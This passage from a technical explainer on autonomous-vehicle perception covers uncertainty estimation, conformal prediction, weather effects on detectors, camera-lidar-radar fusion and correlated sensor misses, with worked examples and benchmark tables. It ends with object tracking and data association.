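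Predicting a variance along with the box takes little extra computation, and it suits measurement noise, such as the blur on a distant car or the few laser points on its far side. A tracker can use the variance to weight each detection, as the Kalman filter weighted a satellite fix. But the network learns to predict the variance from the training data, just as it learns to predict the box, so it can give an unfamiliar object an inaccurate position with a small variance.

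### Measuring disagreement and evidence

Model uncertainty depends on whether another reasonable model would have given a different answer, so it requires a different approach. Monte Carlo dropout estimates it with a single network. Dropout switches off random units in the network during training. If engineers leave it on while the car drives and run the same image through the network 20 times, they get 20 slightly different answers, whose spread indicates model uncertainty. However, 20 runs take about 20 times the computation of one, which is hard to fit into a control loop of 100 to 200 milliseconds. The method is more practical offline, for example to choose which images people should label next.

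A deep ensemble trains several networks separately, usually with different random starting values, and compares their outputs. If five networks give pedestrian scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to a shape at the kerb, the average is 0.58 and the standard deviation is 0.35. If all five give 0.58, the average is the same but the standard deviation is zero. The first case suggests model uncertainty, and the second looks more like an ambiguous image. According to *Real-Time Evaluation of Perception Uncertainty and Validity Verification of Autonomous Driving* (2023), ensembles are more accurate than Monte Carlo dropout. Five networks need five times as much training and in-car computation as one, although they can run in parallel if the hardware allows it.

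*How To Effectively Train An Ensemble Of Faster R-CNN Object Detectors* (2023) reduces the computation an ensemble needs by sharing the first stage, which proposes regions that may contain an object, among several prediction heads. But if the shared stage proposes no region around a pedestrian, every head misses the pedestrian, so differences between their predictions can't reveal the error.

Evidential networks are designed to provide the same information from a single run. The network outputs an amount of evidence, e_k, for each of K classes, rather than a probability. Adding 1 to each amount and summing the results gives S. The probability of class k is then (e_k + 1)/S, and the uncertainty is K/S. With three classes and evidence of 27, 0 and 0, S is 30, the first class has a probability of 93%, and the uncertainty is 0.1. With no evidence, each class has a probability of one third and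 the uncertainty is 1. An ordinary classifier would also give each class one third if the image resembled all three equally, so the uncertainty value can help distinguish that case from a lack of evidence.

The method needs about as much computation as an ordinary detector, which makes it attractive where a car doesn't have enough computing power for an ensemble. Its weakness is that the network must learn how much evidence to output. The training data can't show it how little to output for kinds of objects they don't include, so it may still output a lot.

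None of these numbers comes with a guarantee, and the spread of an ensemble can be much too small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) cites a test by Timans and colleagues on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Intervals based on a deep ensemble covered the true box 21% of the time, while conformal intervals with a 90% target covered it 88% of the time.

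### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a detector's past errors to decide how much margin to add, however badly calibrated the detector is. Suppose engineers want to enlarge each pedestrian's box enough to contain the whole pedestrian 99% of the time. They collect 999 labelled pedestrians that the detector found but did not train on. For each one they record a calibration score, which is how far the box would have to grow on every side to contain the pedestrian.

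They then sort the 999 scores and take the one at position

(n + 1)(1 − α) = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

where n is the number of scores and α is the error target of 1%. If the result is not a whole number, they round it up. Suppose the 990th smallest score is 0.4 metres. From now on the software enlarges every pedestrian's box by 0.4 metres on each side.

The scores don't have to follow a bell curve for this argument to hold. If the next pedestrian's score and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order is as likely as any other, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It therefore falls among the lowest 990 at least 99% of the time. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new pedestrians. With one particular set of 999 independent scores, the true coverage will usually be between about 98.3% and 99.5%.

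Conformal prediction needs only a table lookup and an addition at run time, so it suits cases where engineers have plenty of representative data and need a stated error rate. However, it makes the bounding boxes larger. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), which applies the method to aircraft landing, finds that stricter coverage generally means bigger boxes. On a road, an oversized box around a pedestrian on the pavement can extend into the car's lane and cause needless braking.

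The choice of score also affects the size of the margin. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) handles the four edges of an image box separately and gives each a quarter of the error allowance. If the total allowance is 1%, each edge gets 0.25%, and the rule selects the 998th smallest of 999 scores. The margin then depends on the most extreme errors in the sample, so a single mislabelled image can change it.

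Enlarging boxes doesn't help with objects that the detector missed. To control misses, engineers can apply the same idea to the detection threshold. Taylor and colleagues use a method called conformal risk control, which picks the highest threshold that satisfies

[n / (n + 1)] × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the average share of objects missed per calibration image. With 99 images and a miss budget of 20%, the measured share must be no more than 19.2%. The small difference allows for the limited sample. If the detector gives some objects no box at all, even the lowest threshold may not meet the budget.

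### Why 99% overall can mean 90% in fog

The conformal guarantee is an average over whatever conditions the calibration data contain. Suppose coverage is 99.5% in clear weather and 90% in fog, and fog makes up 5% of frames. Overall coverage is then

0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 90% = 99.0%

so the system meets its target. Of 10,000 frames, 9,500 are clear and contain about 48 failures, while the 500 foggy ones contain 50. The failure rate in fog is 20 times as high, and a car that spends its whole morning in fog has 90% coverage all morning. If the company expands to a coast where 30% of frames are foggy, the overall figure falls to 96.7% without any change in the software.

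Weather also undermines exchangeability. Fog lasts for minutes or hours, so consecutive frames from one foggy drive have much the same error, just as 2,551 position bounds in Hong Kong amounted to only a few dozen independent samples. A calibration set of 999 frames may therefore contain far less information than the formula assumes.

One remedy is to calibrate each condition separately. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* does this for object classes, since coverage across all classes doesn't ensure coverage for each one. But a target error rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration scores in every group. Ten classes and six kinds of weather make 60 groups, which require at least 5,940 labelled objects, including 99 cyclists in snow.

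Taylor and colleagues tested a separate threshold for each kind of weather. They ran YOLOv8x, a widely used camera detector trained on COCO, without changes on DAWN, a set of about 1,000 real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. They set a limit of 20% missed objects. With a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4% in every kind of weather, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

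Detection was harder in the dark. On BDD100K, a large set of driving images, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought misses back within the 20% limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for each one. That limit is also far too loose for driving, and a stricter one would produce still more false alarms. The detector had no special training for night driving, so these figures are weak evidence about commercial cars. They do show that recalibrating the threshold can't restore information the detector failed to extract.

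The separate thresholds also require the car to identify the current weather. The researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably distinguish fog from other weather, and fog was the condition in which the shared threshold had failed.

A later proposal sets the threshold by comparing the harm of missing a real object with the harm of a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as λ false alarms, dropping a box that has probability p of being real has an expected loss of λp, and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The software should therefore keep the box whenever p is at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, it keeps every box with a probability of at least 10%. This rule needs no weather label, but it works only if p matches how often such boxes are real, so the detector must stay calibrated in the weather where the rule matters.

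### Calibration when conditions change

Beemelmanns and colleagues cite earlier work on image classification, which found that corrections fitted on familiar data fail on shifted data. Taylor and colleagues review two later studies of driving detectors. In one, from 2023, Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one set of driving images and tested it on another, using a threshold chosen on the first set. Only 13% of its detections were wrong, but it missed 58% of the objects.

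In 2024, Kuzucu and colleagues tested detectors on Foggy Cityscapes, an existing set of city street images with artificial fog added. They recalibrated the confidence scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve instead of a single temperature. The calibration error, measured in a way that accounts for box position, fell from 18.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but the fog still made the boxes less accurate.

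### Detection distance in rain and darkness

A driver or a planner mostly needs the distance within which detections are dependable. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows a detector's confidence as it follows a car on a highway. The confidence stays above 0.90 at close range, but beyond about 70 metres it fluctuates and drops as low as 0.24. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector would repeatedly lose and regain the car at that range.

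*Perception Characteristics Distance*, a paper published at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, introduces a metric of the same name, measured in metres. For each image, the researchers multiply the detector's confidence by the overlap between the predicted and true boxes (the area they share divided by the area they cover together). They then estimate the mean and spread of this product at each distance. The metric is the greatest distance at which the product exceeds a quality threshold with more than a chosen probability.

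The spread of a detector's quality scores matters as well as their mean. Suppose two detectors both average 0.6 at 60 metres, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.2, and the quality threshold is 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the first detector exceeds the threshold 98% of the time and the second 69%. If the required probability is 90%, only the first is dependable at 60 metres.

Jiang and colleagues tested five detectors on the Virginia Smart Road, a test track with towers that make artificial rain. A car approached a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian from up to 250 metres away while cameras recorded images, and satellite positioning gave the true distance for each image. The detectors had no extra training for the track. The table gives the average distance for the sedan, in metres, over a range of quality and probability thresholds.

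| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night with streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 | 57 | 4 | 5 |
| Grounding DINO | 93 | 87 | 30 | 34 |
| YOLOX | 73 | 52 | 24 | 32 |
| DyHead | 71 | 66 | 22 | 37 |
| GLIP | 60 | 43 | 37 | 34 |

The detectors that ranked best and worst on a clear day swapped places on a rainy night, so a company that chose by daytime results would have picked the worst detector for the rainy night. Standard accuracy scores can miss this kind of difference because they don't measure how detection quality changes with distance. On the rainy night, DyHead scored higher than GLIP on average precision, a common overall measure, although GLIP was dependable to a much greater distance.

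The pedestrian was harder to detect than the sedan, with average detection distances of 14 to 27 metres on the clear day and 5 to 24 metres on the rainy night. Streetlights increased the detection distance for the sedan with four of the five detectors but reduced it for the pedestrian with all five.

These averages mix strict and lenient thresholds, so they are not guaranteed detection ranges. The team made no recordings on clear nights, so the results can't separate the effect of darkness from that of rain. The amount of rain is also unclear, because the main text gives 64 millimetres an hour and the supplement gives 20 and 40. The team tested only one sedan and one dummy, so the reversal in ranking might not hold for other cars or clothes.

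### Where stated uncertainty follows the real error

Uncertainty estimates are also most useful when objects are distant or partly hidden. *Real-Time Evaluation of Perception Uncertainty and Validity Verification of Autonomous Driving*, from Tsinghua University, trained five copies of a lidar detector and five of a camera detector on KITTI, an older public driving dataset. Across averages for 2.5-metre distance bands, uncertainty about whether an object was present rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.90 for the camera and 0.58 for the lidar. Uncertainty generally rose with occlusion too, though it dipped for the most heavily hidden objects, which were rare in the dataset.

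An uncertainty estimate can look good when averaged over many objects and still be poor for each one. When the Tsinghua team compared the ensemble's spread with the actual error, the correlation for sideways position was 0.32 for lidar and 0.18 for the camera. A correlation of 0.32 means the predicted uncertainty accounts for about 10% of the variation in the error. For height, the camera's correlation was only 0.06. The correlation was higher for the direction an object faced, at 0.66 for lidar and 0.57 for the camera. A planner might reasonably use such estimates to leave more room around distant objects, but it could not rely on the spread to find which particular box was half a metre off.

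### Five detectors and one stop sign

An ensemble can also fail when its detectors all make the same mistake. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested this with five off-the-shelf detectors on the approach to a stop sign (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*). Most of the tests ran in CARLA, a driving simulator. The first set contained 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four levels of occlusion. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and more obstructions, including altered signs.

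The car drove at 30 mph. For a speed of s km/h, a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f, the researchers calculated its stopping distance in metres as

s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 f)

The stopping distance on dry asphalt is about 26 metres. The tests required the five detectors' average score to reach 0.75 before that point and stay there. Rain lengthens the stopping distance, to about 51 metres in the study's own wet-road example. Every scenario used the dry figure, so the rainy tests were more lenient than a real wet road would be.

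In clear conditions with an unobstructed sign, the average score passed 0.75 in good time and the spread narrowed as the car approached. Fog and low sun degraded detection the most. With a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign in clear weather, the average was still near zero at the stopping distance and didn't reach 0.75 until the car was less than 14 metres away. With the same ambulance at night in rain, the average rose to 0.68 at about 17 metres, then fell to 0.55 at 14 metres before recovering. In both runs the detectors disagreed widely between about 26 and 11 metres, so the spread gave a warning, but a late one.

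The warning disappeared in other runs. When the researchers changed the sign's colour, texture and contrast in clear weather, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached, and the spread narrowed. The detectors' scores now consistently indicated that there was probably no stop sign. All five detectors were trained on COCO, so they may share its gaps, and their different architectures don't make their errors independent. The scoring rule makes this worse by setting every individual score below 0.20 to zero. If all five detectors gave the sign 0.19, the result would be an average of zero and no disagreement.

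Vassilev and colleagues repeated the test with a real car, driven by a human, and a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the average score stayed above 0.75 for some distance, then dropped from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres and recovered just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. The spread of scores widened sharply during the drop, so a system that monitored the spread could have detected the problem.

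At 25 mph, the average stayed near zero from 39 metres down to the stopping distance of 19 metres, with almost no spread, so a monitor that used only disagreement would have rated those 20 metres among the most certain of the drive. The average passed 0.75 only about 13 metres from the sign, roughly half a second too late for the planned stop. This second drive shows that low disagreement does not guarantee a safe detection. Two drives with one type of sign are too few to establish how often this happens, and the simulator's fog and rain are simplified.

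## Combining cameras, lidar and radar

The five detectors that missed the stop sign all used the same camera images, so none of them could provide evidence that the images lacked. Lidar and radar can provide such evidence because they take different measurements. The benefit depends on how often bad conditions affect several sensors at once and on what the software does when the sensors disagree.

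### How light and weather degrade each sensor

In darkness, each pixel in a camera collects little light, and random noise hides detail. Low sun gives the camera too much light. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, a car camera has to handle a brightness range of about 120 decibels, or a million to one between the brightest and darkest parts of a scene. Anything outside the camera's range appears plain white or black. Fog and rain reduce contrast, and a smear of mud on the lens hides the same part of every frame.

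Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night. But fog weakens the laser pulse on the way out and again on the way back, so the power of the echo falls in proportion to

exp(−2ζR)

where R is the range and ζ measures how strongly the air scatters and absorbs the laser light. If ζ is 0.03 per metre, a surface 25 metres away returns 22% of its clear-air echo, and a surface 100 metres away returns 0.25%. Some of the scattered light also reaches the sensor as false points close to the car, and ice or mud on the lidar's window has a similar effect. The survey cites controlled experiments in which the chance of detecting distant objects fell well below 50% in heavy rain and dense fog.

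Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Raindrops are much closer in size to the wavelength, and heavy rain produces clutter at short range. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review of faults in outward-facing sensors, also lists water and dust on the radar's surface and indirect reflections that create ghost targets. The review found much less research on radar faults than on camera and lidar faults.

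*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) compared detectors on nuScenes with simulated weather. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 averaged over object classes. Both misses and false alarms lower it.

| Detector | Sensors | Clear | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | Camera | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 34.7 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
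| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
| CMT | Both | 70.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 66.3 |
| SARFusion | Both | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 68.3 |

Each fusion detector scored higher than both single-sensor detectors in every condition, but some designs lost much more than others. Fog lowered BEVFusion's score by 14 points and SARFusion's by 2.

### Combining probabilities, object lists or features

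The most explicit way to combine sensors is to multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose a camera and a lidar each have the error rates of the detector in the obstacle example, 10% misses and 5% false alarms, and 1% of cells again hold an obstacle. The camera reports an obstacle and the lidar doesn't. The camera's detection has a likelihood ratio of 18, as before. The lidar's non-detection has a ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, because non-detections are much more common in empty cells. Together, the two readings give a probability of about 2% that the cell holds an obstacle.

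If fog makes the lidar miss 60% of obstacles, the lack of a detection is weaker evidence that nothing is there. The likelihood ratio is then 0.63, and the probability of an obstacle is about 10%. If the lidar has failed and reports nothing whether or not an obstacle is there, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 15%. Software that doesn't account for the failure will still compute 2%, and may discard a real obstacle.

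For positions, multiplying Gaussian likelihoods gives the same weighting by variance as the Kalman filter. Suppose the camera places a car at 32 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres, but the lidar detects fog instead and places the car at 12 metres, with a stated error of 0.1 metres. The weighted estimate is 12.05 metres. A consistency check like the one for satellite fixes would flag the 20-metre difference but would not identify the faulty sensor. A radar reading of 31 metres would suggest that the lidar was wrong. Possenti and colleagues make a related criticism of newer fusion methods, which can hide a sensor's degradation without identifying the faulty sensor or the type of fault.

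Engineers can also run a separate detector for each sensor and merge the lists of objects. If the detectors have the error rates above and their errors are independent, accepting an object from either list cuts misses from 10% to 1% but raises false alarms from 5% to 9.75%. Requiring both lists to agree cuts false alarms to 0.25% but raises misses to 19%. If the lidar stops detecting objects without reporting a fault, the car still has the camera's list under the first rule but has no objects under the second.

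Separate lists are easy to test and interpret, but each detector discards weak evidence before the merge. A distant cyclist who scores just below the threshold in both sensors appears on neither list. The software must also match objects across the lists correctly. At 30 m/s, a timing error of 10 milliseconds shifts an object by 0.3 metres, which is enough to break the match, according to the survey.

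Learned fusion combines the sensor data earlier. *Progressive Bird's-Eye-View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes many recent systems that place all sensor data on one grid seen from above, the bird's-eye view. For each camera pixel, a network estimates the probability of various distances and spreads the pixel's features over the grid accordingly. Lidar points already have positions, so the software only has to sort them into cells and encode them. Another network takes the combined grid and outputs boxes.

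The network can now combine weak evidence from both sensors before any threshold applies. But it has no explicit likelihood for each sensor, so how it responds when they disagree depends on its training. If the training data contained no failed sensors, engineers have little reason to expect the network to respond sensibly when one fails.

### When two sensors miss the same object

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same object with a probability of

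10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

or one in 100 million. Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses come from a shared cause that makes both channels fail together. The joint rate becomes

0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + (0.99 × 10⁻⁴)² ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a hundred times worse.

Almost all joint misses now come from the shared cause, so making the other misses ten times rarer would hardly change the total. Adding a third sensor that fails from the same cause would not help either. But if the cause is fog, and the third sensor is a radar that still misses only one object in 10,000 in those conditions, all three sensors would miss an object in fog about once in 10 billion. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives a similar reason for using sensors that work on different physical principles, but warns that this reduces shared influences without eliminating them.

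Two sensors' errors can be dependent across all driving even if they are independent within each kind of weather. Suppose fog covers 1% of driving, and each sensor misses one object in 200 in fog and about one in 20,000 otherwise. Each sensor then misses about one object in 10,000 on average. If the errors are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same object about once in 4 million. This is 25 times the rate from multiplying the averages, because fog raises both miss rates at the same time.

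*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defends the assumption that sensor errors are approximately independent. It treats misses and false detections separately, arguing that in fog a camera tends to miss objects, while a lidar tends to detect false objects because of particles in the air. This distinction is useful but oversimplified, because lidar also misses distant objects in fog and heavy rain, as the experiments cited above showed.

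The paper relies on the assumption because testing the whole system directly would take more than a billion hours, or a year of recordings from 3.3 million cars. If the channels are approximately independent, engineers can test each one separately and then combine the results.

To measure dependence, engineers can record which labelled objects each channel missed and calculate the correlation ρ between the misses. If both channels have miss rate p, the joint rate is

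p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at one in 10,000, a correlation of just 0.01 gives the one-in-a-million result. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports correlations close to 0.60 between image classifiers, even when they had different training data, architectures and starting weights. At that correlation, the joint rate would be about one in 17,000, not much better than a single channel.

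Those experiments used small academic image sets, so the figure may not apply to rare misses on the road. When the researchers gave the networks different toy sensors, made from flat projections of three-dimensional digits, the correlation fell further than with other methods but was still too high to give the full benefit of independent channels. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

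Real joint misses are hard to sample because they are rare. A test with 100,000 labelled objects would contain about ten misses per channel. The expected number of joint misses would be 0.1 with the shared cause and 0.001 without it, so the test would most likely find none in either case. By the 3/n rule used earlier for position bounds, engineers would need about 3 million independent objects without a joint miss to show that the rate is below one in a million, and about 300 million to show that it is below one in 100 million.

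If engineers could assume that the channels miss objects independently, Gottschalk and colleagues' formula would require only about 37,000 objects per channel for that lower rate, but they would need the much larger test to justify the assumption. Engineers can look for joint misses in fog or on test tracks, where failures are more common, though they must then estimate how often such conditions occur in normal driving. People also usually label road data from camera images and lidar points, so an object invisible in both may never enter the test.

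### Detection scores with damaged or missing sensors

Robustness benchmarks corrupt recorded sensor data in a controlled way and measure how far a detector's score falls. *SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) tested BEVFusion on MultiCorrupt, a corrupted version of nuScenes. BEVFusion's nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed, was 70.3 on clean data. The table shows how many points each corruption removed.

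| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer lidar beams | 7.0 | 22.2 | 39.8 |
| Fog | 5.6 | 10.6 | 35.8 |
| Sensors out of spatial alignment | 12.0 | 21.0 | 27.9 |
| Sensors out of step in time | 7.6 | 16.4 | 23.6 |
| Motion blur | 3.5 | 11.7 | 20.4 |

At the mild level, misalignment reduced performance more than fog did, although both sensors still worked. But the severity levels cannot be compared across rows, because no common scale relates "mild" fog to "mild" misalignment.

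*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) collects results for more detectors and more kinds of damage. On nuScenes-C, another set of simulated corruptions, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5 to 27.2 when the lidar lost part of its field of view, and to 27.6 when the software wrongly corrected the lidar points for the car's own motion. Blurred images lowered it by only 3.7 points.

Detectors differ most when an entire sensor is missing. The following table combines mAP figures from Thai's team and Essl's team.

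| Detector | Both sensors | No cameras | No lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 61.6 | 0.0 |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 59.7 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 63.2 | 42.4 |

TransFusion uses lidar to select which parts of the images to process, so without lidar it detects nothing, even with six working cameras. Cars with this design therefore lack two independent ways of detecting an object, although they carry both kinds of sensor. Without its cameras, BEVFusion scores about 9 points below the 65.1 that Zhao and colleagues list for TransFusion-L, a detector designed for lidar alone.

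Training can remove much of this weakness. SB-BEVFusion is trained on a mix of examples with both sensors, lidar only and cameras only. It scores 8 points higher than BEVFusion without cameras and 19 points higher without lidar, with no loss in mAP when both sensors work. MoME sends each possible object to a camera, lidar or combined branch.

A sensor that sends bad data can do more harm than a missing one. In Thai and colleagues' test, crosstalk, in which a lidar picks up pulses from other lidars, reduced MoME's score from 71.2 to 10.8, far below the 42.4 it scores without lidar. Crosstalk doesn't always cause such a large drop, since it lowered BEVFusion's score by only about 1 point in previously published results. The two tests simulated crosstalk with different severity settings, which could explain part of the difference.

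### Large and small gains from adaptive fusion

Uncertainty-weighted fusion is meant to reduce a sensor's influence where its data look unreliable. *CRUISE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares each part of a sensor's data with stored training examples. A vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text, refines the result into a map of uncertainty, and the software gives less weight to the uncertain areas.

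The gains are modest. On aiMotive, a driving dataset with camera, lidar and radar recordings, CRUISE scored an average precision of 68.4, which is 2.5 points above the same team's baseline without uncertainty weighting and 0.6 above the best rival. With simulated blur, bad exposure and lidar noise, it beat the best rival uncertainty method by 1.9 points. It took 0.64 to 0.70 seconds to process each frame on one graphics card, long enough for a car at 30 m/s to travel about 20 metres.

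SARFusion chooses a camera, lidar or combined branch for each object, using the general conditions and the data near that object. Zhao and colleagues report that it beat the best rival they tested by 7.8 points in fog and by 1.3 to 3.2 points in snow, rain and strong sun. But their comparison omits RoboFusion, an older detector that scores 67.0 in fog in Thai and colleagues' table. SARFusion's score is only 2.2 points higher than that in fog, and it is 2.3 points lower than RoboFusion's in snow. SARFusion's component tests used only clean data, where the full design scored 0.4 points higher than a single fusion branch, so they don't show how much choosing branches contributes to the fog result.

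Larger improvements have come from training on damaged data. Thai and colleagues added small correction networks to an existing detector and left the rest of it unchanged. On KITTI-C, a damaged version of the KITTI dataset, the detector's score for cars rose from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow and from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain. On nuScenes, a similar addition to MoME raised the average score under corruption by only 1 point and lowered the clean score by half a point. The correction networks were trained on simulated corruptions, so these gains may not carry over to unfamiliar damage.

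### How far simulated damage resembles real weather

Simulation lets researchers compare the same street with and without fog, which road recordings rarely allow. But results vary widely between simulations. In Thai and colleagues' KITTI-C test, snow lowered the camera-and-lidar detector's score by 51 points before correction. On nuScenes-C, it lowered BEVFusion's score by 6 points and that of PointPillars, a lidar detector, by only 0.1. Simulated strong sun lowered the score of one camera detector, FCOS3D, by 6.7 points but had no effect on that of another, DETR3D. Such figures can help engineers compare designs under one protocol, but they are poor estimates of how much a real snowstorm would reduce a car's performance.

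Real weather can be harder to handle than simulated faults. On aiMotive, CRUISE scored about 66 under each simulated fault but 44.2 on real recordings in rain. BEVFusion scored 76.9 on highways, 73.1 at night and 44.9 in rain. The rainy recordings may also contain more difficult roads and traffic, so rain may not explain the whole difference. But clean recordings with added blur or noise lack many effects of real rain, such as spray from trucks, reflections on wet asphalt and changes in how people drive.

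Most benchmarks also apply one kind of damage at a time, but simultaneous damage matters most for joint misses. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) handles corruption of the camera, the lidar or both, but leaves combinations of corruption types to future work. *MambaFusion* (2026) averaged 68.5 mAP under the nuScenes-C corruptions, down from 74.9 on clean data. It did worse than RoboFusion in snow, which MambaFusion's developers attribute to damage to both sensors at once.

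Possenti and colleagues have released software with 94 fault routines for cameras, lidar and radar, covering hardware, calibration and software faults as well as weather. They show what the faults look like in recorded data but do not measure how well detectors perform under them.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla dropped radar from new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America in 2021 and relies on cameras. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote on X in August 2025 that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention", because it is unclear which sensor to trust when lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras. Tesla also argues that people drive by sight and that roads are designed for it. Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, said in a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman that every extra sensor requires more parts, calibration and software.

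Waymo's sixth-generation system, announced in 2024, combines 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views around the car. Waymo and others who favour this approach argue that sensors that work on different physical principles can compensate for one another at night and in bad weather.

Musk's objection has some support in the benchmarks. MoME did much worse with a corrupted lidar than with none, and a badly designed system could brake repeatedly for radar ghosts. But when sensors disagree, software can use Bayes' rule to favor the one whose reading is more probable given how each sensor fails in those conditions. An extra sensor cannot make the best possible decision worse on average, because the software can ignore it. Real software may have the failure rates wrong, though, as with the silent lidar. BEVFusion's small loss from crosstalk suggests that better design can limit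 the harm.

Human drivers show that visible light can carry enough information for driving in many conditions. They don't show that a particular network can extract that information, and people also crash in fog and darkness. Adding cameras gives a car more views, but fog obscures them all. A camera-only car could still be safe in fog if it detected the problem and slowed down or stopped. The dispute over camera-only cars is therefore partly about how fast, and how often, a car should be able to drive in bad weather.

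Existing benchmarks can't settle whether self-driving cars need more than cameras. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on the nuScenes test set, the best camera-only detector scores 42.2 mAP and SARFusion scores 72.5. But the camera-only detectors date from 2021 and 2022, and all the detectors were trained on a small public dataset. The 30-point gap is therefore weak evidence about a current Tesla, which uses different software and far more data. The companies' road records don't isolate the effect of the sensors either, because Waymo and Tesla also differ in maps, operating domains and human supervision. NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility may show that the cameras failed in particular crashes, but not how often lidar would have prevented a crash.

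A better test would use cars that carry cameras, lidar and radar and record ordinary driving in many kinds of weather. Engineers would train a camera-only system and a multi-sensor system on the same drives, with similar effort, and replay new drives through both. For clear days, darkness, glare, rain and fog separately, they would count the pedestrians and vehicles that only one system detected in time to brake, and how often each system would have braked needlessly. If lidar and radar rarely caught anything the cameras had missed and often triggered needless braking, Tesla's position would look much stronger. If they caught many pedestrians at night and in fog that the cameras missed or detected too late, with little extra needless braking, a camera-only car would have to drive more slowly in those conditions to be as safe.

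## Keeping track of objects that are hidden or misclassified

Detection and fusion describe the road at one instant. A single frame doesn't show how fast a cyclist is moving, or that a pedestrian is still standing behind a van that has just pulled up. The tracking module provides this information by linking detections over time into tracks. It repeats the same prediction and correction steps as a localiser, but it must first work out which object each detection came from. A localiser doesn't have this problem with satellite fixes, because they all refer to the car itself.

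### Matching detections to tracks

Engineers call this step data association. The software predicts where each tracked object should be now and compares every detection with every prediction. As with satellite fixes, it divides the squared difference by the expected variance and rules out any pair whose result exceeds a limit called the gate.

Suppose two pedestrians are walking away from the car in single file. The tracker predicts that they are 10 and 12 metres away, and the detector reports people at 11.2 and 13.8 metres. If the expected variance of each difference between a predicted and a reported distance is 1, the scores are as follows.

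| Track | Detection at 11.2 m | Detection at 13.8 m |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted at 10 m | 1.44 | 14.44 |
| Predicted at 12 m | 0.64 | 3.24 |

A simple tracker takes the best pair first, so it matches the detection at 11.2 metres to the second pedestrian. With a gate of 3.84, the first pedestrian then has no detection and the detection at 13.8 metres has no track. The software records one pedestrian as missing and another as new, although the two pedestrians have just walked a little faster than predicted. A better tracker compares whole assignments, with a fixed penalty for each track or detection left unmatched. It matches the first pedestrian to the detection at 11.2 metres and the second to the one at 13.8 metres, for a total score of 4.68. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the best assignment quickly, even for dozens of objects.

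The score can also include size, colour and label, which helps when two people stand close together. But if the software only matches detections to tracks with the same label, a labelling error leaves the old track without a detection and starts a new track with no history.

### Committing to one assignment or keeping several

Even the best assignment can be wrong. Suppose two people walk towards each other behind a parked van, and a moment later one person emerges at each end. The tracker calculates a 60% chance that they passed each other and a 40% chance that both turned back. If it keeps only the first explanation, it may swap their histories and have no alternative to return to.

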